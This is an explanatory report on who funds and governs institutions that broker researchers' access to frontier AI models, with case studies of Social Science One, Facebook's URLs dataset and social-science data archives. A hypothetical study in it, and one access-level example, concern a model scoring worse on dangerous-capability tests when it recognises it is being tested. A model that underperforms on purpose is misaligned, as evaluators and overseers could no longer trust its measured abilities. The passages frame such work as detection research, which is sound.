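# Who Controls and Who Pays for Institutions That Broker Researcher Access to AI Models

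## What an access broker does and where it can be captured

An access broker is an institution that arranges for outside researchers in universities, non-profits and small firms to study AI models that developers build and control. Depending on its design, it handles the selection of researchers, the terms, the security, the funding, or all of these. Researchers need brokers mainly for frontier models, those at or near the most capable level of their time, because a handful of companies own them and very few outsiders could afford to build anything comparable.

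### Why outsiders need permission

Most frontier models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) on its own servers. Outsiders send text in and get text back through a chat page or an API (an interface that lets a program send the questions automatically). They get deeper access only if the developer grants it, and even ordinary querying depends on the developer's terms of service. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, reviewed six developers. It found that companies could suspend the accounts of researchers testing a model for harmful behaviour, and that few companies ran an adequate appeals process.

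The effect on research was already visible in 2023. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed 66 AI safety papers and recorded how the researchers had accessed the models they studied. Of 37 papers from company laboratories, 26 used models the company had built. Of 18 academic papers, one had that kind of inside access, ten used openly downloadable models and five used an API. The sample leans towards industry because it began with the publications of five AI organisations and followed citations from there. Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven of them, all academics, described access as a major factor in whether a project went ahead, and some had dropped projects for lack of it.

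Open models are a partial substitute for closed ones. In 2023, several interviewees wanted to study abilities that appeared only in the largest closed systems. That complaint becomes outdated quickly as open models improve, but researchers studying how a particular commercial product behaves still need access to it.

### Access levels

An access level is how much of a model a researcher can use or inspect. Bucknall and Trager distinguish five forms of access: sampling outputs, fine-tuning (further training on chosen data), inspecting the internals, modifying them, and receiving background information such as training data. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) groups permissions like these into three levels, each of which also covers documents and working time.

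| Level | What the researcher can do | A study it permits |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts, read answers and sometimes the model's written reasoning; see basic documents | Measuring religious bias across thousands of prompts |
| AL2, grey-box | Also fine-tune the model and see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words | Testing whether a little extra training removes a model's refusals |
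| AL3, white-box | Also read and alter internal activity; see detailed training and testing records | Looking inside a model for signs that it is underperforming on purpose |

Research at the first level can be very cheap. *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane) estimated that a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, probably used less than $100 of computing. The third level is much harder to get. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had only about a week, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. These judgements rest on public information, so private arrangements may have gone further. Charnock and colleagues designed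 the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, so a scientist with an open-ended question may want a mix of permissions that fits none of the three.

A developer can give researchers white-box access without handing over the weights, by letting them send instructions to its servers and receive only the measurements. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) distinguishes which part of the model is on offer, what a person may do with it, and which groups may do so. A broker can easily decide which groups get access, but the developer will usually have settled the other two.

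### One project, from application to publication

Suppose a university team suspects that a frontier model scores worse on tests of dangerous skills when it recognises that it is being tested. The team wants to record the model's activations (the internal values it computes while answering), train a small classifier to detect this recognition, then suppress that signal and see whether the scores rise. The study requires AL3 access and several months. The results could embarrass the developer, which relies on such tests when it calls the model safe.

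The team begins with an application, which is already influenced by whoever wrote the call for proposals. That could be the broker's scientific board, the payer or the developer. Harrington and Vermeulen noted that the developers OpenAI and Cohere told applicants which research areas interested them most, which may steer what people propose. A security agency would probably ask for work on weapons and hacking. This bias is hard to find afterwards, because nobody can count the proposals that researchers never wrote. If the application goes straight to the developer, the developer also learns what the team suspects long before there is any result.

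Someone then has to judge the quality of the proposed experiment. Independent scientists are the obvious choice, but they may not know whether the developer's systems can record activations on the scale proposed, so some advice from the company is hard to avoid. The company can use that advice as a veto, because only it can check a claim that something is technically infeasible. Where developers alone choose who gets access, personal connections seem to help. Harrington and Vermeulen cite an earlier study that reported a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into its programmes. OpenAI acknowledged that its outside testers for GPT-4 leaned towards English-speaking academics from the US, Canada and the UK.

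*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) offers a detailed guide to security vetting. It reports the work of a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The taskforce drew on 39 experts, including developers' staff. The paper rates how far each type of access assists each type of harm. Reading a model's internals rates high for theft and accidental exposure, and changing them carries the most risk of all. The imagined team, which wants to do both, would face staff screening and a check of its own computer security. A large institute can pass these more easily than a small university department.

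The developer, a government agency or the broker could do this vetting, and any of them could reject an awkward project on security grounds without giving reasons the team could contest. The ratings would not settle such a dispute, since Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and accept that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google, itself a developer, supported their project.

The contract can determine what anyone learns from the research. Hurel and colleagues list clauses on intellectual property, on destroying data, on reporting dangerous capabilities to the developer within a set number of hours, and on legal protection for good-faith research. All of these have sensible reasons behind them, but a broad destruction clause also prevents a second team from checking the first team's work, and a loosely worded non-compete clause might stop the first team from repeating its experiment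 on a rival's model. A university negotiating alone will probably sign something close to the developer's draft. A broker that uses one standard contract with every developer is in a better position to refuse such terms.

Next the team needs a computing budget. A doctoral student interviewed by Bucknall and Trager pointed out that API experiments get expensive when the researcher wants statistically significant results. A payer can therefore approve a project but grant only a third of the requested budget, which may leave the result too noisy to publish. Free credits from the developer also make the team dependent on the developer, because the team will want more next year. When the US National AI Research Resource was still a plan, Anderljung and colleagues proposed avoiding this by giving researchers a public computing budget that they could spend on models hosted by other organisations.

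Even after the agreements are signed, the developer still runs the machines. Harrington and Vermeulen warned that a company might serve researchers a slightly different model from the one the public uses. It might also withdraw a version halfway through a study. Commenters on *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, complained that safety filters on new models had blocked ordinary research, including document review. Hurel and colleagues assign the developer every technical control in their scheme, along with the review of query patterns. This is reasonable security practice, but it means the company could watch an experiment as it runs and learn the result before the researchers do, unless the broker keeps the logs and shows the developer only what looks like an attack.

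Before researchers publish their findings, the developer has a fair claim to remove details that would help a thief or an attacker. But it has too much power if it alone decides which details those are, or can take as long as it likes to decide. After a six-month delay, the researchers could be describing a model that few people still use. Setting a fixed period for objections and having the broker rule on them would limit that power, provided the broker is independent enough to rule against the developer.

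### Routes to capture

Capture happens when an institution's decisions steadily shift toward the interests of a party it should be independent of. This can happen without a bribe or any single scandalous decision. A captured broker might repeatedly reject projects that trouble one company while giving a defensible reason for each refusal.

The familiar way to capture an access broker is through its funding. A funder that can end the grant next year doesn't need to issue instructions, because staff will guess what displeases it. AI companies can also capture a broker by controlling its access to models, and public funding does not prevent this. Harrington and Vermeulen report that the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, could not get access to some models before release, although the companies had voluntarily committed to provide it. A broker would be in a worse position, because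 without models it has nothing to offer researchers.

Whoever appoints a broker's board has influence that outlasts any one grant, because the board sets priorities and hires the director. Movement of staff between developers and the broker is harder to police. The people best able to judge an experiment on a frontier model have often worked for a developer or may hope to, and excluding them all would make the broker less competent. The usual compromise is to require staff to disclose their interests and observe a waiting period before handling a former employer's case.

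A broker can also be wrong because it knows only what a developer chooses to share. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who attributed a model's odd behaviour to a training method, then learned after publication that the developer had not used it on that model. Outside testers depend on developers in the same way. Charnock and colleagues mention that METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

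Secrecy hides the other routes to capture, and outsiders sometimes help maintain it. In the discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, one commenter argued that METR had good reason to keep quiet about any special access, because other groups would otherwise pester the developers for the same, and everyone depended on the developers' goodwill. Another objected that safety researchers were now making the companies' arguments for them. The objection seems right for a broker, because outsiders can't compare accepted projects with rejected ones if they don't know who received which access.

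### Paying, governing, selecting and owning

A broker's money can come from three main sources. An appropriation is money that a legislature grants to a public body, often one year at a time. It makes the broker less dependent on companies but exposes it to elections and budget fights. Charging developers puts the cost on the firms whose products need study. If the charge is voluntary, a company can stop paying when it dislikes a finding. A levy, a compulsory charge for a stated public function, removes that threat but gives the industry a reason to lobby over the rate. Philanthropic donors can provide money faster than a legislature, but they have favourite subjects, and some have ties to a developer.

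The party that pays for a broker need not hold the other powers. Another party can govern it (appoint the board and write the rules), a third can select projects, and the developer can keep owning the model. In the scheme Anderljung and colleagues sketched, the state would pay, a public body would run the platform, and companies could continue to host their own models. A pooled fund, in which one body holds money from several payers and chooses the recipients, lets developers contribute without picking projects. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), suggested that a neutral third party, instead of the developer, decide which uses of a model to permit.

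Ownership is the hardest of these powers to work around. Anderljung and colleagues expected that persuading developers to take part would be the biggest challenge, and considered paying them, which would mean money going from the broker to the companies. *Model access for third-parties* says philanthropists could probably cover even very large computing bills, and expresses much more concern that developers might not release their best models to outsiders at all.

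### Research and assessment

Brokering research differs from commissioning an assessment, though both may require the same access. An assessor is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or safety claims. Whoever commissions the assessment sets the question, usually about one model, and expects a verdict, often before a release date. In open-ended research, the scientist chooses the question, the work may take a year, and the answer may not concern a particular product. Capture makes an assessment's verdict too favourable, whereas in brokered research it more often skews the choice of subjects, so whole topics may go unstudied even if each published paper is sound.

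Charnock and colleagues and the RUSI taskforce both wrote about evaluations. Their work applies well to security and permissions but offers little guidance on choosing between two good research proposals. Policy also supports access for evaluators more firmly than for other outside researchers. The EU code commits its signatories to give independent evaluators adequate access and time, whereas Harrington and Vermeulen found in 2024 that neither the EU's AI Act nor policy in the UK and US required developers to give access to outside researchers in general.

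### Who does the job in late 2026

Several bodies do parts of an access broker's work. Some developers run their own schemes, such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which vets security researchers and covers only that field. What is now Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary testing agreements with developers, the National AI Research Resource supports academic computing, and Executive Order 14409 provides for early access by approved "trusted partners". Developers have also brought assessors inside their companies. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports one such arrangement, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed more limited agreements with four assessors on November 16.

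No institution appears to broker access to frontier models through the whole process, from an open call for proposals to deep access and publication. In May 2026 Hurel and colleagues found no shared international framework for outside access and described the decisions as ad hoc. In 2024 Harrington and Vermeulen urged policymakers to create an independently mediated access programme, but nobody seems to have built one that has a right to access the models it would need.

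## Social Science One and the Facebook URLs dataset

A programme close to the one Harrington and Vermeulen wanted for AI had already existed for social media. In 2018 Gary King, a Harvard social scientist, and Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, founded Social Science One to arrange academic access to Facebook's data. It had an open call for proposals, independent peer review, outside money and a promise that researchers could publish without the company's approval. But it had no right to the data, and the main dataset arrived about eighteen months late.

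King and Persily devised the project a few days after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which began when an academic sold Facebook users' data to a private company in breach of an agreement with Facebook. Politicians and journalists were also asking whether foreign influence through social media had affected the 2016 US election and the Brexit referendum. Facebook therefore had reason both to cooperate with researchers and to fear sharing data with them.

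### Two groups of academics

*A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (King and Persily, 2019) addresses a conflict between access to company data and freedom to publish. Companies will show an academic everything if the academic signs a confidentiality agreement and lets the company approve publications. Academics who insist on publishing freely see much less, and may misread it because interpreting the data often requires knowing how the company's systems work. King and Persily proposed giving full access to one group and the freedom to publish to another.

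A small core group of senior scholars would sign confidentiality agreements and see whatever data, systems and policies they needed. In return, they would need the company's approval to publish from that material and could not apply for the project's grants. A larger group of outside academics would apply for data on specific topics and publish freely. To protect these academics from bad data, the core group would certify that what Facebook supplied was legitimate. It would also make the final decision on proposals, so that it could stop a project that would run into secret litigation or trade secrets and cause the company to pull out.

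Peer review was meant to prevent favouritism. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC), a non-profit, organised reviews modelled on those of the US National Science Foundation. Ethics specialists then examined the proposals that passed, to guard against another scandal like Cambridge Analytica. Neither Facebook nor the donors chose the reviewers or the winners.

The money came from foundations so that Facebook could not buy favourable findings. Because donors have their own politics, King and Persily recruited eight foundations with different outlooks, including the Charles Koch Foundation and the Omidyar Network, and pooled their contributions. Researchers received grants from the pool through the SSRC, and no foundation's money could support a study alone. Facebook was not allowed to require its approval before publication, so that the company could not suppress findings. If Facebook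 broke the agreement, Social Science One had a duty to say so publicly, without asking permission.

### What Facebook kept

King and Persily were open about the powers they had left with Facebook, and argued that no firm would take part without those powers. Facebook and the funders chose the first co-chairs, who then appointed everyone else. Facebook also had a say in the general topic, and could restrict a project that threatened privacy, its legal obligations, its proprietary information or its competitive standing. These grounds were broad, given that the research was about Facebook's own products.

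Facebook described the research as "entirely prospective", meaning it would concern upcoming elections. The dataset researchers eventually received began in January 2017, two months after the US presidential election that had done the most to prompt the project.

Facebook's decisive power was its control over privacy decisions. About half a year after the launch, Social Science One explained in an update that the academics could decide which datasets were useful and ethically appropriate, while Facebook's legal team decided what privacy law permitted the company to do. Facebook also employed the engineers who had to build the dataset, so it controlled the timetable. The academics' only real sanction was to complain publicly.

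Researchers' contracts also included some of these powers. As King and Persily told applicants in 2019, Facebook had no right to approve papers but could review them for private or confidential information. The co-chairs said they would report any abuse of this review. Researchers also had to promise not to patent any invention that resulted from the company's confidential information. The co-chairs had negotiated a single agreement for all universities, so no researcher had to negotiate with Facebook's lawyers alone. This part of the design seems to have worked well.

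### Twenty months instead of two

The project launched on July 11, 2018 with a call for proposals to study web links (URLs) shared on Facebook. Outside researchers waited more than a year for even a reduced version of the dataset, although Axios' *Facebook gives researchers massive data set to study misinformation* (2018) reported that the company had handed over about a petabyte of data covering almost every public link that users had clicked.

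In the update half a year later, the co-chairs admitted that Facebook could not yet deliver the promised dataset. They acknowledged their duty to tell the public if Facebook reneged, for instance by withholding embarrassing data, but said they did not believe this was happening. They said the delay arose because privacy experts, some from Social Science One, had found better protections that took time to build. That may well have been true, but the episode also shows a weakness in the sanction, since a broker that still hopes to receive the data has a strong incentive to accept an innocent explanation for a delay.

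In April 2019 the SSRC announced the first grants. According to Facebook's *First Grants Announced for Independent Research on Social Media’s Impact on Democracy* (2019), they went to more than 60 researchers at 30 institutions in 11 countries, and the company played no part in choosing the recipients. By August the programme had selected 83 scholars, and its funders had set Facebook a deadline. Nelson (2019), in *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson*, reported that they recommended winding the project down if Facebook did not deliver the specified data by September 30. The delay had already made some approved research difficult or impossible.

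In September, Facebook released a reduced dataset known as "URLs light". It showed how often people had publicly shared each link, along with fact-checkers' ratings and users' reports of spam, hate speech and false news. It did not show who had seen or clicked the links, so researchers could count false stories but not tell which age or political groups they had reached.

The foundations decided not to extend their support. In a statement issued on October 1 and updated in December, the Hewlett Foundation blamed technical and legal complexities and said the project would end "as planned" that year. Social Science One and Facebook replied jointly that they would carry on, and thanked the funders for a "planned one year term". John Arnold, one of the donors, said more bluntly in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Facebook Gives Researchers Too Little Data to Complete Project, Donor Says* (2019)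 that the data could not answer most of the questions researchers had proposed.

By then the co-chairs had also become more critical. On December 11, 2019, they and Social Science One's European advisers signed a statement calling the situation "untenable" and the reduced dataset extremely limited in scientific value. They doubted that the current model could make substantial progress. They asked Facebook to commit at its highest level to releasing accurate data, and they asked the major platforms to put in writing any legal barrier they believed prevented access. They also wanted independent auditors to check the data, because every finding depended on trusting the platforms to supply complete and accurate data.

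The full dataset followed in February 2020. King and Persily wrote in the announcement, *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, that they had expected the work to take about two months, but it had taken twenty. They had spent most of that time negotiating with Facebook over privacy and trying to get different groups inside the company to agree.

| | What researchers expected | Reduced version, September 2019 | Full version, February 2020 |
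|---|---|---|---|
| Links | About 2 million a week | 32 million in total | 38 million in total |
| Rule for including a link | Shared by 20 accounts, at least once publicly | About 100 public shares | About 100 public shares |
| Contents | Figures by place, demographic group and ideology | Public shares, fact-checks, user reports | Also views, clicks and reactions by age, gender, country and month, and by political leaning in the US |
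| Period | Not fixed in the reports | January 2017 to February 2019 | January 2017 to July 2019 |

The full version averages roughly 280,000 links a week over its 31 months. That is far below the expected 2 million, although the comparison is rough because the expected figure would count a link more than once if it circulated for several weeks. The dataset was still far richer than anything an internet company had given academics before. Social Science One's *New Data, New Datasets, New Research Projects* (2020) reported more than 100 approved scholars in seventeen teams by August 2020, and by then Facebook had extended the data to 46 countries.

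### What the funders could enforce

The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment organisation, tied its $1.35 million commitment to outputs and milestones. It also paid an independent technologist to judge whether the early datasets were good enough for the planned research. Drinkwater (2020) reports in *Lessons learned and our continued pledge to uncover the impact* that Social Science One did not meet its obligations and that Omidyar therefore never released the money.

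The condition protected Omidyar's money but could not make Facebook deliver the data, because it bound only Social Science One. Drinkwater names Facebook's failure to deliver on time as the biggest reason the collaboration failed. A grant milestone gives a funder little leverage when the grantee depends on a third party that has no agreement with the funder and does not need the grant.

Withdrawal had the same problem, because it ended the SSRC's grant programme but left Facebook with the data and a continuing partnership with Social Science One. The SSRC honoured its current researchers' grants in full whatever happened to the data, which was fair to them but left the funders even less to withhold. The ultimatum may still have had some effect, since the reduced dataset appeared in the month of the deadline. But Facebook had been working on the privacy system since at least the start of the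 year and might have released the data then anyway.

Amy O'Hara and Jodi Nelson evaluated the project independently, and the Hewlett Foundation published their report. According to Drinkwater, they found that the project did not succeed. She concedes that the funders made mistakes in setting up its governance because they rushed to seize the opportunity. The Charles Koch Foundation was less critical, saying the project had fallen short "in certain respects" but that bringing such different partners together had been worthwhile.

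The foundations' money also covered less of the work than the original plan suggests. In April 2018, Nelson said in *Statement from SSRC President Alondra Nelson on the Social Data Initiative* that Facebook would contribute no money and that its role would end once it supplied the raw, anonymised data. By 2020 the company had spent more than $11 million and assigned more than 20 full-time staff, according to Nayak's *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research on social media’s impact* (2020), which calls Facebook the project's largest contributor. Hewlett's 2018 grant to the SSRC for the project was $1 million (Hewlett Foundation, *For Support Of The Social Media And Democracy Research Initiative*, 2018). The donors had taken over the research grants, but preparing the data was expensive and had to happen inside the company. An AI broker would face similar costs if a developer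 had to build secure tools for studying a model's internals, and a fund that pays only for researchers' time would leave the developer in charge of that work.

### How privacy protection limited the research

Facebook protected the full dataset with differential privacy, a technique that keeps published tables almost the same whether or not they include any one person's actions. The company added a random positive or negative number to each count, and these numbers averaged out to zero.

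Suppose, using invented figures, that this noise typically moves a count by about 10, and that 12 young women in one country clicked a certain link in a certain month. The table might show 3 clicks, or 25, or even a negative number. If a researcher adds up 10,000 cells like that one, the true total is 120,000. The measured total will typically be off by only about 1,000, because most of the random errors cancel (independent noise in a sum grows with the square root of the number of cells). The researcher can therefore learn a lot about a large population but very little about a small group. King and Persily conceded that some valid questions might become impossible to study. For most others, they compared the effect to having a large sample instead of the whole population.

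Noise also distorts relationships between variables. If a researcher tests whether groups that see more false stories also share more of them, and the exposure figures are noisy, an ordinary regression will understate the link. In the simplest case, the estimated slope shrinks to V/(V + S) of its true size, where V is the real variance in exposure and S is the variance of the noise, so the estimate is half the true slope when the two are equal. In more complicated analyses, noise can also exaggerate results, as Social Science One's *Analyzing Data From Facebook* warned. Evans and King developed corrections, and free software for them, in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*. Their methods remove the bias but leave the answers less certain than the original data would have.

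The minimum of 100 public shares attracted less attention and may have done more harm. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021), in *Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, compared the Facebook data with browsing records from Nielsen's representative US panel. In December 2018, fake news sites received 10% of clicks in the Facebook dataset and 2.5% in the panel. The dataset included 84% of the fake news links that panel members had clicked on Facebook, 50% of the credible news links and only 23% of the rest. People share fake news publicly more often than they share shopping pages, so the threshold kept much of the fake news and excluded much of everything else, a bias that adding up more cells does not reduce.

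Facebook researchers ran one of the supporting analyses, and one author disclosed a significant financial interest in the company. Both are reasons for some caution, although the main comparison used Nielsen's data, which Facebook did not control.

### Was privacy a pretext?

Facebook cited the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its own consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. According to King and Persily, the company sometimes argued that these rules prevented researchers from analysing data about individuals even after Facebook had removed identities or aggregated the figures. The co-chairs disagreed. They had thought that grouping the data by link, vetting the researchers and auditing their analyses would give enough protection. But they also acknowledged that Facebook had just paid a $5 billion fine and would bear the consequences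 if the co-chairs' reading of the law was wrong.

Some critics thought privacy was an excuse. A German team with access to the data argued that Facebook wanted the credit for cooperating without the risk of damaging findings. They noted that CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for tracking public posts, gave similar engagement figures with no added noise and let its users see who had reacted to a post. They also asked why the company needed the 100-share threshold if differential privacy already guaranteed anonymity. The European advisers complained that Facebook reviewed and approved businesses for access to its data interfaces and could do the same for scientists. In 2021 the technology site Input reported that the FTC had told Facebook in writing that the consent decree did not bar exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

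The argument about the threshold is weaker than it looks, because noise hides what a person did with a link but not the address itself. An address can be private, as with a family photo album or a personal payment page, and the threshold was meant to keep such addresses out. Allen and colleagues suggested a better fix, which was to publish only the website's name for rarely shared links. The CrowdTangle comparison is stronger, but CrowdTangle covered public posts, while the URLs dataset also counted views and clicks, which users had never made public. The FTC's letter weakens one of Facebook's legal reasons but has no bearing on European law.

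The donors also disagreed about Facebook's motives. Arnold was not convinced that Facebook had acted in bad faith but admitted to some cynicism, while Jesse Blumenthal of the Charles Koch Institute was confident that everyone had acted in good faith. Motive matters less to the design of a broker than it might seem, because an honest but nervous legal department could block the data as effectively as a cynical one, and Social Science One had nobody to appeal to. King and Persily eventually asked regulators to create legal protection for research and even to compel platforms to share data, a route the EU later took in its Digital Services Act.

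### The missing half of America

In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the US figures were wrong. The company had left out users with no detectable political leaning, about half of its American users. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that researchers had been using the data for two years. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino, one of the European advisers who had asked for independent auditing in 2019, discovered the problem. Feinberg wrote in the *Independent* that Giglietto had compared the dataset with figures Facebook had published about its most popular content.

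King and Persily's design made the core group responsible for certifying the data. Any checks the group made missed the omission, and an outsider caught it only because Facebook had released some overlapping figures. Persily, by then a former co-chair, called the error a "fundamental breach of promises", as quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. Researchers said they had lost months of work.

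Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in their *Addendum* to the research note, repeated their analysis on the corrected data and found that the fake news share of clicks fell from 10% to 7%. The missing users clicked on less fake news, so the error had made Facebook look worse and does not seem to have been an attempt to flatter the company. The dataset still overstated fake news about threefold because of the threshold. Someone studying an AI model through a developer's servers is in a similar position, but may have no published figures to check against.

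### The 2020 election study

For the 2020 US election, Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) tried a closer partnership, in which outside academics worked with company researchers on experiments that changed what consenting users saw in their feeds. King and Persily recommended Natalie Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker to form the outside team, and the two then invited fellow members of Social Science One, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. This was quicker than an open competition, but researchers outside that circle had no call for proposals to answer.

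Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) said the academics had full independence and took no money from the company. They had the final say over the papers' conclusions. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, independently observed the whole process and could comment on it publicly, a safeguard that Social Science One lacked.

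The partnership produced experimental evidence, which the URLs dataset could not provide. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023, and found that changing people's feeds or removing reshared posts did not reduce polarisation during the campaign. They were about two years late. The journalist Mathew Ingram reported that the team had first planned to publish in summer 2021, and that the lead researchers blamed the delay on the time needed to sort and analyse the data. A later working paper from the study, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), came out more than four years after the election.

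Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but said the project was no model for future collaborations. He called it "independence by permission", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta held all the data and gave the academics only certain kinds, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Facebook’s Algorithm Is ‘Influential’ but Doesn’t Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*. Meta also influenced the order of the work. Wagner recalls in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* that the company's researchers expected the feed experiments to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first. That could have been ordinary scheduling, but it made the first headlines likely to suit the company.

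By most accounts Meta behaved well, and Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* reads Wagner as finding that the company largely kept its promises. The later design therefore got useful data to academics, at least for one election and one invited team, but Meta still decided what data was available to them and whether to repeat the project. Meta also publicly interpreted the results. When the papers appeared, its executive Nick Clegg wrote that they added to evidence that its platforms' key features alone do little political harm. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* reports that academics who had produced the studies disagreed.

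## ICPSR and the UK Data Service

Social Science One spent most of its time waiting for data that only Facebook could release. A data archive avoids this problem by holding its own copies. Survey teams, government departments and sometimes companies deposit datasets with the archive, whose staff preserve them and control who may use them. Two of the largest archives in the social sciences are the Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research (ICPSR), founded at the University of Michigan in 1962, and the UK Data Service. The British service dates from 2012 but grew out of the UK Data Archive, which opened at the University of Essex in 1967 and is still its lead partner, according to the UK Data Service's *Host organisations*.

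ICPSR and the UK Data Service have both lasted for decades, though they are funded and controlled in nearly opposite ways. ICPSR has hundreds of paying members, who elect its council, while the UK Data Service has one main funder, which also decides its future.

### Members' votes and funders' money at ICPSR

Universities join ICPSR and pay annual dues so that their staff and students can use its collections. ICPSR had 823 member institutions in June 2024 and took in $27.4 million in the financial year ending that month. Dues supplied $4.7 million (17%), an average of about $5,700 per member. Grants and contracts for specific projects supplied $20.0 million (73%), and a summer school in research methods brought in $1.9 million. Dues made up a similar share of revenue, 18%, in 2011–12, when ICPSR had grants and contracts from twenty federal and private agencies.

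Project money also pays for much of the rest of the organisation. Research grants usually include overhead, a percentage added to the direct costs to pay for buildings, computers and administration. According to ICPSR's *October 3-4, 2024 Council Minutes* (2025), overhead and related computing charges supplied $8.4 million of the $15.6 million core budget in the 2024 financial year. If ICPSR lost half of this income, the shortfall would be about $4.2 million a year, nearly as much as its members pay in total. Its reserves of about $10 million would cover the shortfall for a little over two years, or longer if costs fell along with the grants.

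The funders who provide this money have no vote. Under ICPSR's *Constitution*, each member institution chooses a representative who casts one vote, even though dues vary by membership category. The representatives elect a twelve-member council, choosing six members every two years for four-year terms. The council sets the dues, approves the budget, makes the rules on which grants ICPSR may seek, and can end the agreement with the host university.

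Council elections are not fully open. A committee made up mostly of sitting council members proposes the candidates, although the representatives can add names. ICPSR described the six new members who took their seats for 2026 as "approved" at its 2025 meeting, which sounds more like endorsing a slate than choosing between competing candidates. But all nominees must come from member institutions, so a company or a federal agency would find it hard to place its own people on the council.

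The University of Michigan has more influence than any other member. ICPSR's director answers to the university as well as to the council. In the 2024 financial year, ICPSR paid about $2.2 million in building charges, university taxes and similar costs, and received about $0.4 million in support from the university and its Institute for Social Research. ICPSR could in principle leave the university, but this would be expensive because its staff and servers are in Ann Arbor.

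Funders influence ICPSR mainly by choosing which projects to pay for. An agency can finance or end a whole archive on one subject within ICPSR without taking part in its council. ICPSR's constitution limits this influence by reserving dues for services to members. A similar rule at an access broker would prevent any single grant-maker from shutting down its basic service.

### A single funder in Britain

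The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), a public funding body, set up the UK Data Service and has paid for it and its predecessors since 1967. The ESRC's current award to the service is £37.5 million over six years, to 2030, or about £6.25 million a year. Other research councils add money for particular projects. Non-commercial users pay nothing, so a small charity has the same access to most of the collection as a rich university.

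A six-year award lets the UK Data Service hire staff and build systems without worrying about the next annual budget. It also gives the ESRC few chances to punish the service for research the ESRC dislikes. But if costs rise by 3% a year and the payments stay level, the sixth year's money will buy about 14% less than the first year's. The service also depends on a single renewal decision, and has no membership income to fall back on if that decision goes badly.

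Users of the UK Data Service don't elect anyone to oversee it. According to the service's *Enabling high-quality social science research*, an independent advisory committee, established in 2019, meets twice a year to advise on strategy. Its members act as "critical friends", and the published description mentions no power to overrule the ESRC. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, provides a second outside check. It has accredited the service until March 2030 to prepare and provide data under the Digital Economy Act 2017, which governs much research use of government records. A similar accreditation could suit an AI broker, because an outside body could judge the broker's security without running the broker or choosing its projects.

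### How a researcher reaches sensitive data

The UK Data Service sorts its data into three tiers. Anyone can download open data. Safeguarded data carry some risk of identifying people, so users must register and accept a licence, with extra conditions for the more detailed files. Controlled data are the most detailed and can include tax, business or health records, and researchers never receive a copy of them.

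An economist who wants to use controlled data to study whether a factory's closure reduced its former workers' pay must first become an accredited researcher, which involves showing relevant qualifications or experience, taking a course on confidentiality and passing a test. The project then needs separate approval, which depends partly on whether it serves the public, and the department that owns the data may take part in that decision. After approval, the economist works through SecureLab, a remote desktop that displays the data while the files stay on the service's servers. Some datasets require a secure room, such as a SafePod, a small booth that universities host.

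Before the economist can take results out of SecureLab, trained staff check every table and chart for anything that could reveal a person or firm. The danger is often hard to see in a single table. If one table gives the total income of 50 households in a village and another gives the total for the 49 that own their homes, anyone can subtract one total from the other to learn the income of the one household that rents. The staff would ask the economist to merge or remove some of the figures.

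These steps follow the Five Safes, a framework that Felix Ritchie and colleagues at the UK's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s. It breaks an access decision into five questions, which also apply fairly well to AI models.

| | Question | Control for sensitive data | Nearest equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | Approval of each project | Scientific and ethical review of the proposal |
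| Safe people | Will these researchers follow the rules? | Training, a test and a signed agreement | Staff screening and a contract |
| Safe settings | Does the place of access prevent misuse? | SecureLab or a secure room | Experiments run on guarded servers |
| Safe data | How much harm could the material itself do? | Removal of names and addresses | Choice of access level |
| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal a secret? | Staff checks before release | Removal of details that would help a thief or attacker |

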